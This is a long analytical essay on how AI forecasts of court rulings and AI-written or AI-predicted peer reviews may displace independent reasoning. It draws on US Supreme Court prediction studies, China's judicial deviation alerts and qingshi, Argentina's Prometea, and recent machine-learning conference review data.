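In *Predicting the Court* (July 2026), Stillwell and Harrington tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but much of the models' success on individual votes came from the Court's usual split between conservatives and liberals. The models predicted ideological splits too often, especially in politically prominent cases that the justices settled on narrow, technical grounds. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

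Stiglitz's results follow the same pattern. His model did best on 6 to 3 decisions, many of which followed the usual ideological lines, and got eight of nine right. It got six of ten right when the vote was 7 to 2. It also correctly predicted 90 percent of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, but only two-thirds of those from March to May. Stiglitz concludes that the June cases are controversial but not especially hard to forecast.

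These results matter for percolation. If ideology largely determines a vote, another careful lower-court opinion would probably change little, and the justices would lose little information if a forecast replaced it. But a good argument could persuade the justices on a technical question where they have no strong prior view. The models forecast these cases less well, so lower-court judges who relied on them would be using the least accurate predictions in the cases where their own reasoning is most useful.

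A single correct forecast proves little about a model's skill. In *Trump v. Barbara*, a case from the 2025 term, the Court rejected the president's attempt to restrict birthright citizenship. The Economist's forecasting tool, SCOTUSbot, had predicted that he would lose, but so had many human observers. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, reports that the exact line-up of justices was harder to predict because the judgment drew support from both ideological blocs.

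*Chatrie v. United States* was a harder test. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to get Google's location records for phones near the scene. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants. National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave three commercial legal tools the main case documents and asked each for a forecast before the Court ruled, so none could look up the answer. All three predicted that Chatrie would win, two by 5 to 4 and one by 7 to 2. The Court later ruled 6 to 3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

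The tools got the broad direction right when many journalists did not, though the always-reverse rule would also have predicted a win for Chatrie. The comparison with the appeal court is more important. Fourteen of its fifteen judges had voted against him, but for different reasons. Across the whole court, seven judges thought no search had taken place, seven thought one had, and one left the question open. The judges wrote eight concurring opinions and a dissent. If they had adopted a forecast of the Supreme Court's decision, they might have matched the eventual result more closely, but most of that written disagreement would not have reached the justices.

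### Cases that nobody brings

Stiglitz fears that heavy use of forecasts could discourage people from bringing cases that might change the law, reduce the number of published decisions, and lead judges to defer to the forecast.

His main example of the danger to new cases is *Brown v. Board of Education*, which he thinks a model would probably have got wrong. In the years before the ruling, the Court had demanded more equality between separate facilities for Black and white students but refused to reconsider segregation itself. Some people who knew the Court well were also doubtful, including Thurgood Marshall, who led the legal campaign and later became a justice. He doubted that a majority was ready to overrule the old precedent.

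Marshall's doubts make the example weaker evidence against the model, because human experts also struggled to foresee the reversal. They also show that the harm depends on how people respond to poor odds. If a calibrated model gives each of twenty lawsuits a 15 percent chance, about three should succeed. A civil rights organisation might accept seventeen defeats to win three new precedents, but a person paying for a single lawsuit may well give up.

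Most of the loss might come from less famous cases. Stiglitz thinks law develops mainly through decisions that distinguish earlier rulings, as the trial judges in Devins and Klein's study once often did. If lawyers drop the lawsuits that could lead to such decisions, few people outside the field will notice.

Stiglitz's training data include the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, so his model could learn that the current justices will overturn some kinds of precedent. It has much less to learn from when the justices change direction in a way they haven't before. Stiglitz left out cases from before 2010 because they are less useful for predicting what the Court will do next, but this also leaves the model with fewer examples of the Court changing its mind.

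Accuracy figures barely reflect this weakness. Rice University's *Inside the court* reports that Roberts said at the university in March 2026 that his Court had overturned precedent less often than the Court did under former chief justices Earl Warren and Warren Burger. If reversals of precedent are rare, a model could miss every one and still score well over a term. In a small example of the problem, the Irish magazine Village reports that SCOTUSbot gave the firm answer that Trump should have lost his 2024 presidential immunity case by 7 to 2 or 9 to 0, whereas the Court had largely sided with him.

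### Settlements without opinions

Legal philosophers as different as H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller treat guiding people's conduct as one of law's central purposes, and unpredictable law cannot do that. A cheap, accurate forecast could help people who cannot afford a lawyer and spare both sides a trial whose result they can already foresee.

The opinions lost to settlement would matter less if forecasts removed mainly the easy cases. A simple calculation shows why this may not happen.

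Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff expects a 70 percent chance of winning, so a trial is worth $60,000 to them after costs. The defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 40 percent and expects to lose $50,000, including costs. The defendant won't pay the $60,000 the plaintiff wants, so the case goes to trial. If both instead trust a model that puts the plaintiff's chance at 50 percent, the plaintiff will accept anything above $40,000 and the defendant will pay up to $60,000, so they settle even though the model predicts no clear winner.

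A forecast that both sides share can keep uncertain cases out of court as well as hopeless ones, because it removes the disagreement about the likely outcome that would have led the parties there. The remaining cases would come largely from people who want more than the money at stake. A company may want a precedent that protects it from many similar claims, while a convicted defendant may pursue any chance of freedom. Courts would still hear hard questions, but from less typical litigants.

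Stiglitz says this kind of loss has already happened in the law of online consumer contracts. Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found in a 2020 study that state courts were deciding fewer such disputes, which left judges less opportunity to develop the law. That decline began without forecasting models, so the study shows that a legal field can run short of decisions, but not that prediction causes the shortage.

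### Judges who know the odds

Roberts's remark that defying a confident algorithm might take "a great deal of courage" came from the same conversation at Rice. He also told prospective law students that AI makes mistakes "but so do young lawyers". His concern applies even to accurate forecasts, because a judge who rules against one and is later reversed will look as if they ignored a clear warning.

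In April 2026, Justice Sonia Sotomayor told law students at the University of Alabama that accurate forecasts suggest the justices "may not be stepping out of our normal thinking", according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings 'shows we're way too predictable'*. In Stiglitz's test, she and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson were the easiest justices to predict, with 86 percent of their votes forecast correctly.

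Predictability is weak evidence of a closed mind, because a judge who applies the same principles consistently will also be easy to forecast. Stiglitz suggests that Sotomayor and Jackson may reveal their views more openly at oral argument, since removing the argument data reduced the model's accuracy for each of them by at least ten percentage points. They may also be easier to predict because they are in the minority and have less control over which cases the Court takes. Many of the hard cases divide the conservative justices, whose votes are then harder to predict.

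The justices have noticed the technology, but nobody has shown that it has changed a ruling. At an oral argument about arbitration, Justice Samuel Alito jokingly asked a lawyer known for his AI experiments whether the Court should "ask Claude to decide this case", and the lawyer said no. Better evidence on deference comes from court systems that already use prediction tools and from experiments with machine advice.

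### Forecasts that tell judges where to look

Predictions can also lead judges to reason more. The machine filter proposed in *Statistical Precedent* would estimate how often an appeal court has reversed cases like the one it is deciding. The filter is meant to address a severe shortage of time. The appeal courts' caseload grew by 1,436 percent between 1960 and 2010, and by 2017 they heard oral argument in fewer than one case in five. They issue almost 90 percent of their decisions as brief, unpublished opinions that create no precedent.

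Ryan Copus, who devised the proposal, would use the estimates in three ways:

- If a panel affirms a decision that the model gives a 90 percent chance of reversal, the court would flag the ruling and send it to judges outside the panel. An unpublished ruling of this kind would also go on a public high-risk list.
- A probability close to 50 percent would count as a reason to publish an opinion, because judges on the court seem to disagree about the law.
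- A very high or low probability would mark a case as easy, so the court could assign it to staff lawyers and save the judges' time.

The first two uses would give a higher court more reasoning to work with. A flag arrives after the panel has reached its decision, so it doesn't have to replace the judges' own analysis. But judges who expected to be flagged might check the number in advance and avoid a ruling that would attract attention. Copus's concerns include bias towards the status quo, litigants who game the system, and models that malfunction.

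A probability near 50 percent may mean that the law is unsettled, or only that the model predicts poorly on that subject. Stiglitz faces the same difficulty with criminal procedure, where his model got only six of ten cases right. The law may be unclear, the model may be weak in that area, or defendants facing prison may press unusually uncertain claims. A court using Copus's system would need people to read some of the cases near 50 percent to tell which explanation was right.

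### Making courts harder to predict

Stiglitz wants prediction to be possible but imperfect, and he thinks courts can adjust its accuracy by controlling the data they release. He suggests three ways to do this.

The mildest option is to change when an appeals court names the three judges who will hear a case. The District of Columbia Circuit usually names them about two months before argument, hoping that some parties will settle. The Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until the morning of argument. Later disclosure has few drawbacks and would make forecasts less precise while the parties are negotiating. It would not affect forecasts of the Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally hear each case.

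Courts could also issue more unsigned opinions, which would give a model less information about each judge. Stiglitz stresses that an unsigned opinion can still be well reasoned. But hiding judges' names in the appeal courts would remove information that the Supreme Court can use, since the studies of borrowed language and circuit splits found that the justices respond to the reputation of the judges below. Hiding names only at the Supreme Court would avoid this problem, although it would make it harder to hold individual justices to what they have written.

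The most drastic option is to stop publishing dissents. The Court of Justice of the European Union does not publish them, and Germany's constitutional court did not until 1971. Stiglitz acknowledges this would be a dramatic step for the United States. In the appeal courts it would also defeat its own purpose, because dissents contain much of the independent reasoning that forecasts could displace.

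Suppressing only the Supreme Court's dissents would leave the lower courts' reasoning intact, but lawyers and lower-court judges would lose arguments that sometimes help change the law later. It would also take years to affect forecasts much, because developers could still train models on the current justices' past votes and opinions, which are already public.

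## Courts that already use prediction: China and Argentina

Nobody has shown that a forecast changed an American ruling, but some legal systems already use predictive software. In China, judges draft judgments on systems that compare the result with past cases and raise an alert if it differs too much. In Argentina, a prosecutor's office used a program called Prometea to draft its advice to the highest court of the city of Buenos Aires. Both systems are used in the intermediate layer, so they are mainly relevant to the third premise, that forecasts displace judgment there. Chinese judges also have a much older way of finding out what their superiors think, which shows roughly what a perfect forecast would do.

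### Asking the higher court first

In *qingshi*, or a request for instructions, a lower court asks the court above it, orally or in writing, how to decide a pending case, waits for the reply and rules accordingly. China Justice Observer's *The Case-Instructing System in Chinese Courts* (2018) summarises a 2005 article by the law professor Wan Yi, who attributes the practice to several causes. Judges in the lowest courts hear most first trials, including many that raise new and difficult questions, but tend to be less professional than the judges above them. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest, wants every court to apply the law in the same way. The court system, like the rest of the Chinese state, is also run from the top down.

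Wan's main criticism is that qingshi makes the appeal "illusory". The court that answers the request is usually the one that would hear the appeal, so a losing party has to persuade judges to reject their own advice. The higher court also learns nothing about what the trial judges would have decided, because the judgment it reviews follows its own answer.

Judges also have personal reasons to ask higher courts for instructions. Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Use of Advisory Opinions By the Judiciary Draws Media Fire* (2005) describes cases in which officials from powerful government agencies press for a favourable ruling. The judge may face discipline from a higher court for giving in or anger the officials by refusing, and an instruction from the higher court shifts responsibility away from the judge. Supreme People's Court Monitor's blog post *Supreme People's Court Updates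 Its Request for Instructions Procedures* (2023) reports a similar explanation from an experienced judge, who said that lower-court judges ask partly to avoid "making mistakes" that could harm them personally or lead to a reversal.

In the formal version of qingshi, the lower court does send some of its reasoning to the higher court. Under rules in force since September 2023, the Supreme People's Court answers questions of law but not of fact, and generally only from the courts directly below it. The requesting court's adjudication committee, a body of senior judges, must discuss the question first. The court then submits the views of the panel that heard the case and the results of a search of earlier decisions. The Supreme People's Court should reply within two months but can extend the deadline.

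Like certification in the United States, this procedure lets the authority see arguments from a live case before it commits to an answer. But the Chinese court must follow the reply without citing it as the basis for its decision, so the written judgment doesn't show where the answer came from. The rules also don't cover informal requests, and no statistics exist on how often courts make formal or informal ones.

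### From court leaders to software

Court leaders used to supervise Chinese judges by reviewing their draft judgments. Reforms that began in 2014 gradually restricted this power, raising concerns that judges were unsupervised. According to China Justice Observer, the Supreme People's Court responded by requiring judges to consult similar cases. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) quotes a provincial high court that described the change as a move to "algorithm-watching-person".

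The search follows the court hierarchy. A judge looks first for a Guiding Case, one that the Supreme People's Court has chosen as a model for all courts. There were only 173 of these at the end of 2021, so most searches soon move on to the Court's other decisions, then to those of the provincial high court and eventually to those of the judge's own court, as Supreme People's Court Monitor's *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts* (2022) explains. But Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* notes that the lowest courts may be tempted to follow the intermediate court above them, which usually hears the final appeal, even when higher courts have written clearer and better-argued opinions.

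Software does much of this searching. The best-known national system, Faxin 2.0, has been part of the courts' electronic case files since 2020. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, describe how it works:

1. The software finds past decisions that resemble the new case and shows the judge the usual range of results, such as a band of prison sentences or damages.
2. The judge drafts a judgment. If the result differs materially from what the software recommends, the system issues a deviation warning.
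3. The system records the warning under the judge's account, and court supervisors may then review the case.
4. It also logs every search and every recommendation that the judge accepts or overrides. These records become part of the data on the judge's performance.

The parties see only the final judgment and its ordinary reasons, so they never learn whether there was a warning, what range the software suggested or whether a supervisor stepped in. Local platforms differ in what they require. Luo reports that judges must justify a deviation to court leaders before they can proceed, and that some systems automatically propose a correction. The Diplomat (2019) described a function that sent the warning straight to the judge's superiors, then mainly in criminal cases.

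The software compares patterns in the cases and does not look for the legal reason behind each decision. A judge with a good ground for distinguishing an earlier case therefore still gets a warning if the result is unusual. Lim and Akdemir report that officials screen the database of past cases for anomalies, errors and politically sensitive material, so the range of usual results is based on decisions the authorities were content to keep.

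A deviation alert therefore estimates what courts have normally done in similar cases, after officials have removed some of the exceptions, rather than how the appeal court will rule. But the judge also learns from it what supervisors are likely to question, so it works partly as a prediction of how the authority will react.

Requiring judges to justify a deviation could be useful because it makes them give reasons, as American trial judges do when they distinguish a precedent. But the explanation goes to the leaders of the judge's own court and may never appear in the judgment that an appeal court reads. Judges who accept the usual range also don't have to explain why.

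Despite these rules, Chinese judges don't necessarily follow every precedent from above. Xu (2025), in *Rethinking China's emerging case law system*, studied more than 10,000 judgments from 2019 to 2021 and rejected the common view that Guiding Cases bind Chinese courts in practice. However, a study of published judgments can't show how private alerts affect a draft, because the parts a judge abandons are not published.

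### The case for the alerts

The official argument for these tools starts from a serious credibility crisis in China's courts in 2012, when there were scandals over corruption and inconsistent results. Papagianneas and Junius (2023) analysed the policy documents behind the reforms in *Fairness and justice through automation in China's smart courts*. In those documents, the reformers blame corruption mainly on undue interference in cases, expect machines to make fewer mistakes than people, and treat uniform application of the law as a condition of fairness. Papagianneas and Junius also criticise scholars who describe tighter control over judges as an unfortunate side effect, because that control may be what the reformers wanted.

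Equal treatment is the strongest part of this argument. If two people steal goods of the same value in different towns, most people would think it unfair for one to get twice the sentence because of the judge. An alert can catch that disparity. It could also help a judge resist a local official who wants a favour for a company, because the judge can point to the usual range and to the record that a departure would leave. The protection is much weaker if the pressure comes from the leaders of the judge's own court, who see the alerts.

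These benefits are greatest in routine cases, where many past cases are truly comparable. A new question has no usual range of outcomes, and the nearest past cases may resemble it only on the surface. Luo reports that keyword filters sometimes reject complex or unconventional claims as early as the filing stage.

### What researchers have measured

There are few measurements of these effects, and the clearest come from prosecutors. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, used data from Shanghai's prosecution service on the "206" system, which recommends sentences based on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentencing recommendations prosecutors made with the system and 65.6 percent of those made without it. Cases handled with the system also took 23 percent less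 time.

Judges' agreement with the recommendations doesn't by itself show whether the software improved them or made prosecutors better at predicting judges. The system learned from past verdicts, so prosecutors could use it to estimate what judges usually impose, and judges would then be agreeing with an estimate of their own habits. Prosecutors have also used the system mostly in simple, high-volume cases, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025). Judges may accept more recommendations in such cases even without the software.

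Wu and Lin also found signs of more consistent sentencing and less arbitrary detention. But a narrower spread of sentences is hard to interpret. Suppose one judge gives eight months for a theft and another gives fourteen for a theft of the same value, and both give eleven when they use the software. The change is an improvement if the original gap came from the judges' temperaments, but if it came from facts the software doesn't record, the system has removed a distinction that a judge had thought about.

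Their fieldwork suggests that some of the lost differences were of the second kind. Prosecutors who began by looking at the recommended sentence found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts might have justified a different one. Some also used the prediction to bargain. A prosecutor could show a suspect a likely sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defence lawyers had no access to the system and often did not know that prosecutors were using it.

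No comparable figures seem to exist for reversals or the quality of written reasons. Luo's fieldwork suggests that judges now start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it, and that appeals are becoming less meaningful. His account explains how the pressure works but cannot show how common it is.

### A rule that AI only assists

China's Supreme People's Court does not allow AI to replace judges. The University of Oxford's *China AI Justice Atlas* identifies the Court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI as the principal guidance. Under those opinions, AI assists judges and leaves their discretion in place. The Court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in a March 2026 report to the national legislature that AI must keep an "assistive" role, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026).

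Courts that follow this rule can still differ greatly in how much thinking the judge does. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province told Luo that their drafting platform was "multiple-choice justice" because it left little room for their own views. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that in Shenzhen the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes reasons to support it, and the judge revises them. The Shenzhen method protects the judge's independent answer, but the reasons that a higher court reads may no longer be the ones that led to it, and nothing in the model's task of supporting a given result prompts it to include the judge's doubts.

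How carefully judges revise the text depends partly on how much time they have. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that each Shenzhen judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. That is about three cases a day, assuming 250 working days a year. Courts in dozens more Chinese cities are to adopt the system.

### Why subordinates tell superiors what they already think

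A judge who is free to reject a recommendation can still have good reason to follow it. The economist Canice Prendergast modeled a general version of this problem in *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993). A manager asks a worker to find something out but cannot check the truth directly, so the firm judges the worker by whether the report matches the manager's own impression.

Rewarding a worker for agreeing with the manager encourages careful research, because research makes the worker more likely to find the truth, and so more likely to match a manager who also has some idea of it. But if the worker can guess the manager's impression, the reward also encourages the worker to shift the report towards that guess. The firm can weaken the reward to get more honesty, but then the worker has less reason to do the research. If the worker knew nothing about the manager's impression, an honest report would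 be the best way to match it, and the firm wouldn't face this tradeoff.

Chinese courts reward judges in a similar way. Lim and Akdemir report that judges are evaluated partly on how often higher courts reverse them and how consistent they are with higher-court guidance. American federal judges showed only limited signs of fearing reversal, but they normally hold office for life.

A small example shows how a forecast changes the judge's incentives. Suppose a case has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. The trial judge studies it and finds the right one 70 percent of the time. So does the appeal court, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If the judge rules honestly, both courts are right in 49 percent of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong in 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree in 58 percent.

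The judge now has a forecast that correctly predicts the appeal court's view 80 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the merits. If every case goes to appeal, the results are as follows.

| | Judge rules on own reading | Judge follows the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal court agrees | 58% | 80% |
| Appeal court reverses | 42% | 20% |
| Chance that an answer both courts share is right | 84% | 70% |

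The judge who copies the forecast halves the reversal rate and no longer needs to study the case. The appeal court sees many more rulings that match its own view, but it still has grounds for only 70 percent confidence. Anyone who measured the system by its reversal rate would conclude that the trial judges had improved.

The conflict is sharpest when the judge's own reading and the forecast disagree. The judge's reading is still more likely to be correct, by 59 percent to 41, but ruling that way carries a 74 percent chance of reversal, compared with 26 percent for following the forecast. In this example, copying the forecast is safer whenever it is right more than 58 percent of the time. In the extreme case, qingshi, the judge knows the higher court's view and faces almost no risk of reversal.

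Real judges care about more than their statistics, and many cases never reach an appeal court. The example also assumes that the appeal court decides without reading the trial judge's opinion. A persuasive opinion can change the appeal court's view, which gives some protection to judges who reason well. That protection depends on judges still writing such opinions and appeal judges having time to read them.

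Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. This would help most if the court recorded that opinion and let the appeal court see it. If judges can quietly replace their first opinion after seeing the forecast, they have as much incentive to conform as before.

### Prometea in Buenos Aires

The public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires, which used Prometea, had quite different incentives. It developed the system from 2017 with an AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, under the deputy attorney general Juan Gustavo Corvalán. The office gives the city's highest court, the Superior Court of Justice, a written opinion on certain appeals before the court decides them, and the judges are free to reject it.

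Many of these appeals raised the same questions, such as whether the city owed housing assistance to a poor family, and the office already had standard opinions for them. When a staff member entered a case number, Prometea retrieved the lower courts' rulings, compared their wording with patterns from earlier cases, and selected the standard opinion that seemed to fit. It then prompted for any missing details and produced a draft. Lawyers in the office checked the draft, and a prosecutor took responsibility for the opinion that went to the court.

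The developers reported that the program was 96 percent accurate in choosing the standard opinion. This accuracy measured how well the program matched the office's own practice, not whether the advice was legally right or whether the court would accept it. If the office had held a mistaken position on housing assistance, a program that always repeated the mistake would have scored well.

The court's response is not a much better test. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the judges had agreed with Prometea's suggestion in all 33 cases decided by then. But in repetitive cases the office's standard position usually follows the court's earlier rulings, so human lawyers using the same templates might have had the same record.

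Prometea seems to have removed mostly repetition. Lawyers had already worked out the arguments when they wrote the standard opinions, and their colleagues were largely copying those arguments by hand before the program arrived. According to a 2020 study for the Inter-American Development Bank, the time for one type of housing claim fell from 190 days to 42, and the office could spend the time saved on harder cases. The prosecutors also had less reason to conform than a Chinese trial judge, because their opinions were only advice and they had no reversal rate to protect.

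The risk was that an unusual case would look routine. If the program chose the wrong standard opinion in 4 percent of cases, about forty of every thousand drafts would be built on the wrong one, and unless a lawyer noticed, the court would receive reasoning meant for a different case. Even when the program chose correctly, a lawyer checking a finished draft had less occasion to reconsider the position than one writing the same opinion for the two-hundredth time, who may begin to doubt it. How often either problem occurred is unknown, because the accuracy figure measures only whether the templates matched, not what the lawyers changed or missed.

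Colombia's Constitutional Court tested Prometea to find urgent cases among the huge number of rights claims it receives. The tool it later adopted, PretorIA, sorts and summarises the claims without predicting the decisions. In Buenos Aires, press reports from 2024 describe the prosecutor's office using ChatGPT to draft legal texts. With Prometea, lawyers mainly had to check whether a template fitted the case, because a colleague had already worked out its argument. A general language model can write a new argument for every case, so the person who signs the opinion may be the first lawyer to consider whether the argument is sound.

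## Peer review when AI writes or predicts the reviews

Scientific editors also decide with the help of advisers, many of whom now use language models. An author submits a paper to a journal, two or more referees assess it, and the editor accepts it, rejects it or asks for changes. Large AI conferences publish full papers in much the same way but need more people. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference that received 24,661 submissions. Its 17,886 referees scored papers and wrote reports. For each paper, one of 1,728 area chairs weighed the reports, ran a discussion and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs discussed the borderline papers and helped the program chairs make the final decisions.

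AI can help a referee improve a report, write the report, or predict a submission's score so that editors or organisers can reject it before any referee reads it. Only prediction fits the argument exactly, because it leaves them with no report. An AI-written report does assess the paper, so they lose information only if that report is worse than a person's or repeats the other reports.

### What referees disagree about

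Referees rarely make the same criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into individual criticisms. Only about 26 percent of one referee's criticisms matched any in a second referee's report. The researchers also recruited 45 scientists, who judged 92 percent of the criticisms from each paper's best referee to be correct, and 79 percent of those from its worst. Most of the differences therefore came from referees noticing different real problems. One might question the statistics and another the laboratory method, and the editor needs to hear from both.

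Differences in scores and verdicts are much noisier. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, sent 170 of their 1,678 submissions to two separate committees in 2014. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of them, in line with the 2014 result.

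The committees accepted an average of 22.7 percent of the papers. If both had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 35 percent of the papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so the real committees disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by chance. They accepted 206 and 195 papers and disagreed on about 203, so each committee rejected roughly half of the papers the other accepted.

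Grant reviewers also agree only weakly with one another. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which the correlation between reviewers' scores was 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement.

These results support some use of prediction. A paper can be rejected because it happened to go to a harsh referee, and a model that gives similar papers similar scores would remove some of that luck. But the NeurIPS experiments compared decisions, not the criticisms behind them. Even without the scores, an editor would learn a lot from the reports of referees who disagreed.

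### Two papers with the same mean score

Suppose four referees score each of two papers out of 10, and the editor usually accepts papers that deserve at least a 6. Paper A gets four 5s. Paper B gets two 2s from referees who think the main proof has a gap, and two 8s from referees who think the result is important but have not checked the proof. The editor believes that B deserves an 8 if the proof holds and a 2 if it fails, and that both are equally likely.

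| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 8, 8 |
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| What the reports contain | The work is sound but minor | The result is important, but the proof may have a gap |
| Sensible next step | Reject | Ask a specialist to check the proof |
| Result for 100 such papers, with the reports | 100 rejected | 50 accepted, 50 rejected |
| Result for 100 such papers, with only a predicted mean | 100 rejected | 100 rejected |

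An editor who receives only a predicted score of 5 has no reason to treat the papers differently, and rejects 50 strong papers out of every 100 like B. An editor with a lower standard, who accepts anything that deserves at least a 4, would instead publish 50 papers with broken proofs. The example assumes the specialist is always right. A less reliable specialist would help less, but the editor would still do better than with the mean alone.

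A better model could predict the spread as well as the mean, as Stiglitz's forecaster does by giving a separate probability for each justice. The editor would then know that B is likely to be controversial, which is a good reason to send it to referees, but would not learn from the forecast that the controversy is about a proof.

B's scores might also be spread out only because two of its reviewers mark harshly and two mark generously, in which case a specialist would have nothing to check. The scores look the same either way, so the editor has to read the reports to find out which explanation is right.

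### Helping a referee

The largest test of AI help for referees took place at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference. For *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. About an hour after a referee submitted one of these reviews, an AI system commented on vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed the system to improve the referee's existing points without suggesting new ones. Area chairs did not see the AI's comments.

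Referees revised 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Across all reviews selected for feedback, revised or not, the average increase was 21 words, compared with 7 in the control group.

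This method poses little threat to independent judgment, since referees have already formed a view and put it in writing. It may even give the editor more information. For example, a referee who wrote only that a paper was "not novel" might name the earlier work when prompted.

At ICML 2026, the organisers randomly assigned some papers and referees either to a total ban on language models or to a policy that let referees use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of papers under one policy and 26.5 percent under the other, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews were 5.5 to 7 percent longer under the permissive policy.

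The trial is weaker evidence about AI itself because many referees broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 percent of those under the permissive policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. Detection software classed only 52.2 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0 percent under the permissive policy. The trial therefore compared two groups that both used AI heavily. Equal acceptance rates also can't show whether the conference chose the better papers.

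### How many reviews AI writes

Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated that 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21 percent, were written entirely by AI, and found some AI involvement in more than half. The company reports very low error rates, but other detectors give different totals, partly because they treat polished human writing differently.

Conferences have struggled to control the use of AI in peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 put hidden watermarks in the papers it sent to referees and found that about 1 percent of all reviews broke a ban on AI use that the referees had agreed to. The conference then rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of submissions, over these violations.

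STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose a different response for 2027. In explaining its new rules, its program committee said AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and referees may both use AI. However, each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. The video gives the committee direct evidence of whether the author, though not the referee, understands the work.

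*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers in the main track of AAAI 2026, a general AI conference, in under a day and for less than a dollar each. The system checked each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate steps, with tools for running code and searching the literature. The organisers clearly labelled the AI review and placed it beside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer.

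In a voluntary survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and focused more on minor issues.

### Do AI reviews repeat one another?

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues also had three AI models review each paper. They compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. The two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21 percent of pairs from two AI reviews and 3 percent of pairs from two human reviews.

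Part of this gap comes from length, since the AI reviews contained about four criticisms each and the human reviews about nine. Two lists of four that share one point have one match among 16 pairs, or 6 percent. Two lists of nine that share two points have two matches among 81 pairs, or about 2 percent, even though a similar share of the points overlaps. But a rate of 21 percent on lists of four means about three matches among 16 pairs, so two AI reviewers probably shared most of their points.

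The models in that study were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Recent evidence from real reviews supports the same conclusion. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. He divided the number of shared problems by the number in the shorter list, so if one review raises six problems, another raises eight, and they share two, the overlap is 33 percent. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027.

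The practical loss was smaller than the jump suggests. Three reviews of the same paper raised an average of 19.0 different problems between them for the 2027 conference, down from 19.9 the year before. The third review added an average of 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12. An area chair with three reviews therefore saw about 5% fewer problems than the year before.

AI use probably explains some of the change. When detection software flagged both reviews in a pair, their overlap was 4.5 percentage points higher than for unflagged pairs on the same paper. To test whether similar style was making reviews easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews without changing the points they made, and overlap rose by less than one percentage point. He also ran the detector on reviews from before ChatGPT, to check whether it tended to flag referees who make common criticisms anyway, and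 found no comparable gap.

Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent. Some of those referees may have used AI undetected or changed their habits for other reasons. Gusev does not claim that AI caused the whole increase.

Similarly, when Baumann's team had AI systems review 60 papers from ICLR 2026, the systems' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. A second AI score therefore adds less than a second independent opinion would, for the same reason that eleven courts copying one model were worth little more than one court. Errors that the models share make this worse.

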